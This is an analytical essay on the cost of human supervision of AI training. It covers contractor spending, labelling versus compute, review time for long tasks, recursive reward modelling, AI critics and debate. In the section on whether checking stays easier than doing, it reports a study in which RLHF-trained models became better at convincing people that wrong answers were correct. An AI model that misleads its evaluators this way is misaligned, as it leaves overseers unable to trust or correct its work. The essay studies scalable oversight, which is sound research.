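Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, is an example of how fast this spending has grown. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Mercor passes about two-thirds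 of its revenue on to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The contractors' share would be about $410 million for those six months.

The intermediary's share also belongs in w. If a physicist receives $170 an hour and that is two-thirds of the price, the developer pays about $255.

By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, less than an hour's pay for the physicist, so most of them must work short hours or earn much less than the advertised rates. If $4 million is two-thirds of daily revenue, Mercor takes in about $2.2 billion a year, close to the $2 billion in annual recurring revenue reported in July (Lazarus, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after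 founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026).

Mercor's growth is an imperfect measure of the cost of supervision, because some of it may come from taking business from competitors, and its contractors also help to build tests for finished systems. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. He has an interest in saying so, since his company sells that knowledge, but the investors who valued Mercor at $20 billion in November seem to agree. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software in which AI agents can practise. Automatic checks inside these copies could replace some of the human feedback that Mercor sells.

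### Labelling bills and computing bills

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as computing. They compared the total revenue of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

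The two totals do not cover the same activities. The labelling companies' revenue includes data for experiments, for unreleased models and for customers who were not training any of these models. The computing total counts only the final runs, so it leaves out experiments and abandoned models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge this choice, but it largely determines the result.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much it leaves out. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6 per cent of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. This table shows how the ratio of 3.1 changes if one of those shares applies to the whole industry.

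| Final runs as a share of research computing | Labelling as a share of research computing |
|---|---|
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | 30% |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | 38% |
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 70% |

Labelling then costs less than computing in every case. The estimate is rough because it applies one company's practices to all the others and because Denain and Wu's figures have wide margins of error.

Company accounts provide another check on the cost of labelling. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, divided the expenses of MiniMax and Z.ai into computing, staff and everything else. In the periods it covered, MiniMax spent $86 million on "everything else" and $142 million on research computing, while Z.ai spent $48 million and $183 million. If "everything else" includes the labels the companies bought, labelling cost at most 61 per cent as much as research computing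 at MiniMax and 26 per cent at Z.ai. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI and may rely more on data from other models.

Zhu and Kang's case is stronger for small projects. In one of their examples, training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations. They price the annotations at $100 each, or $60,000 in total. Even at $10 each, the annotations would have cost about 17 times as much as the computing. Their other example, MiniMax-M1, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples. At $100 each, the samples would have cost $14 million, but only if people had labelled every one. A developer that adapts an existing model to a specialised task may well spend more on people than on computing, while the leading laboratories probably spend much less on people than on computing.

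### Judging work that takes days

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026.

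If reviewing a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, one review of a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours and costs about $460 at $170 an hour. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and the cost is proportional to it.

| Review time as a share of working time | Hours per judgement | Cost at $170 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | $46 |
| 10% | 2.7 | $460 |
| 50% | 13.5 | $2,300 |
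| 100% | 27 | $4,590 |

At 10 per cent, judging 10,000 attempts would take 27,000 hours, more than 13 years of full-time work for one person, and cost $4.6 million. A large company can afford that, but it may struggle to find enough suitable experts and get their verdicts before the policy changes.

Comparing two attempts means reviewing both, which takes 5.4 hours and yields at most one bit of information. A verdict on a whole task also leaves the learning algorithm to work out which of perhaps thousands of actions helped or hurt the result. Leike and colleagues regard this division of labour as an advantage, because the reviewer doesn't need to know how to do the task. But the reviewer has already spent hours reviewing, so it makes sense to ask for judgements of separate steps or for written comments, as Ye and Benton did.

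The time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. If review still took a tenth of the working time, the cost of judging the longest tasks once would rise from $460 to about $4,600 over that year. To keep the total bill constant, a developer would have to collect a tenth as many judgements each year as in the year before.

That is close to a worst case, because most useful tasks are much shorter than the time horizon and a developer can train on a mixture of lengths. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, so a program could do much of the judging. The cost of supervision comes mainly from long tasks that a program can't check this way, such as planning a research project or advising a client on a merger.

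There is little public data on how people judge long tasks. On *DSArena* (2026), a user sets a data-analysis task, two models each carry it out and write a report, and the user votes for one report without knowing which model wrote it. The site collected 2,038 votes in four months, or about 17 a day. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a similar site for ordinary conversations, received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day around the start of 2024. The average user cast 2.6 votes on DSArena and at most 2.7 on Chatbot Arena, so the gap comes almost entirely from the number of users.

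DSArena lets voters select reasons for their votes, including greater accuracy, better code, a better report, better charts and a faster result. A user can judge the charts at a glance, but checking the accuracy may mean repeating part of the analysis. A reward model trained on quick votes would therefore probably learn more about the quality of the charts than about accuracy.

### Judges with assistants

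Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. It uses systems trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones:

1. People train several assistants on narrow tasks that they can judge without help.
2. They use those assistants to judge a harder task, and train a new system on the resulting judgements.
3. The new system helps them judge a task that is harder still.

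Suppose a company wants to train an agent to write payroll software, and an expert takes 2.7 hours to review each attempt. The company first trains three assistants. One tests the tax calculations, another lists all the data that the program sends elsewhere, and the third explains what each file does. If each assistant needs 5,000 human judgements that take ten minutes each, training all three takes 2,500 hours. Suppose a review then takes half an hour with the assistants' help.

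| | Without assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Training the assistants | 0 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Reviewing 10,000 attempts | 27,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Total | 27,000 hours | 7,500 hours |

The assistants pay for themselves after about 1,100 reviews. They may also be useful for the next project, which would make them cheaper still. However, if the second assistant fails to list a connection that leaks salaries, the expert will probably miss the leak too. Training would then reward programs that contain the leak, and an agent trained this way might later help judge other software.

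An assistant can also write critiques that point out possible faults. The person then only has to check whether each fault is real, which is usually quicker than searching for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time, and the model found more bugs than the reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

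A single critic may be wrong or misleading, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each earns reward for winning. They hoped that a falsehood would be harder to defend than to expose. If an answer depends on a hundred steps and one is wrong, the opponent can point to that step, and the judge has to check only that step.

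Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many judges already had strong opinions. Judges who watched a debate were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate than judges who consulted a single AI adviser. This gain is smaller partly because the comparison group also had help.

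Skywork AI's annotators used more ordinary assistance, search engines and AI models, which made their labels much more useful. According to Liu and colleagues, the company's rules required annotators to check factual claims with a search and told them to have a model run any code that might be incorrect. Annotators could not leave the verdict entirely to a model.

These experiments give stronger evidence that assistance improves judges' accuracy than that it improves their speed. Someone who follows a debate or looks up every claim may well spend longer than someone who trusts a first impression. In the cost formula, this kind of assistance raises t but makes each judgement worth more. It saves money when it replaces a long expert review or a large number of unreliable verdicts.

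### Whether checking stays easier than doing

Recursive reward modelling depends on Leike and colleagues' assumption that, for many tasks, judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. By "easier" they may mean that judging takes less labour or fewer insights. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A proof may require an idea that nobody has had for fifty years, but once it is written, a competent student or a proof checker can follow each line. If the assumption still holds as tasks get harder, people with good assistants could supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

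The assumption that judging work is easier than doing it is most plausible when a fault is visible in the result. It is weaker when the judge must show that something is absent. One failed payment is enough to show that payroll software has a bug, but successful payments, however many, can't rule out a hidden way in for a thief. To rule that out, the judge would have to consider everything the program might do, and a good programmer could have written a safe one in less time. The assumption is also weaker when results take too long to appear. A company may not find out for five years whether a merger was a good idea, and until then the judge can assess only the argument for it.

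Training can also make checking harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that its answers were correct. People approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming. The time that was enough to check the original model was therefore too short for the trained one.

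With several hours or a good critic, people might have caught most of the errors, and Shlegeris's argument about time applies here. But the finding does mean that a developer cannot measure review time once and base the budget on that measurement.

The cost of supervision depends largely on how review time grows with task length. If 2.7 hours were enough to review a task of any length, each judgement would still cost about $460. If review always takes a tenth of the working time, the cost rises as fast as the time horizon. If the expert has to redo the work, a 27-hour task already costs $4,590 to judge. A developer could find out which case applies by planting known faults in tasks of different lengths and timing how long reviewers take to find them, with and without assistants. The reviewers would have to repeat the test after each round of training.
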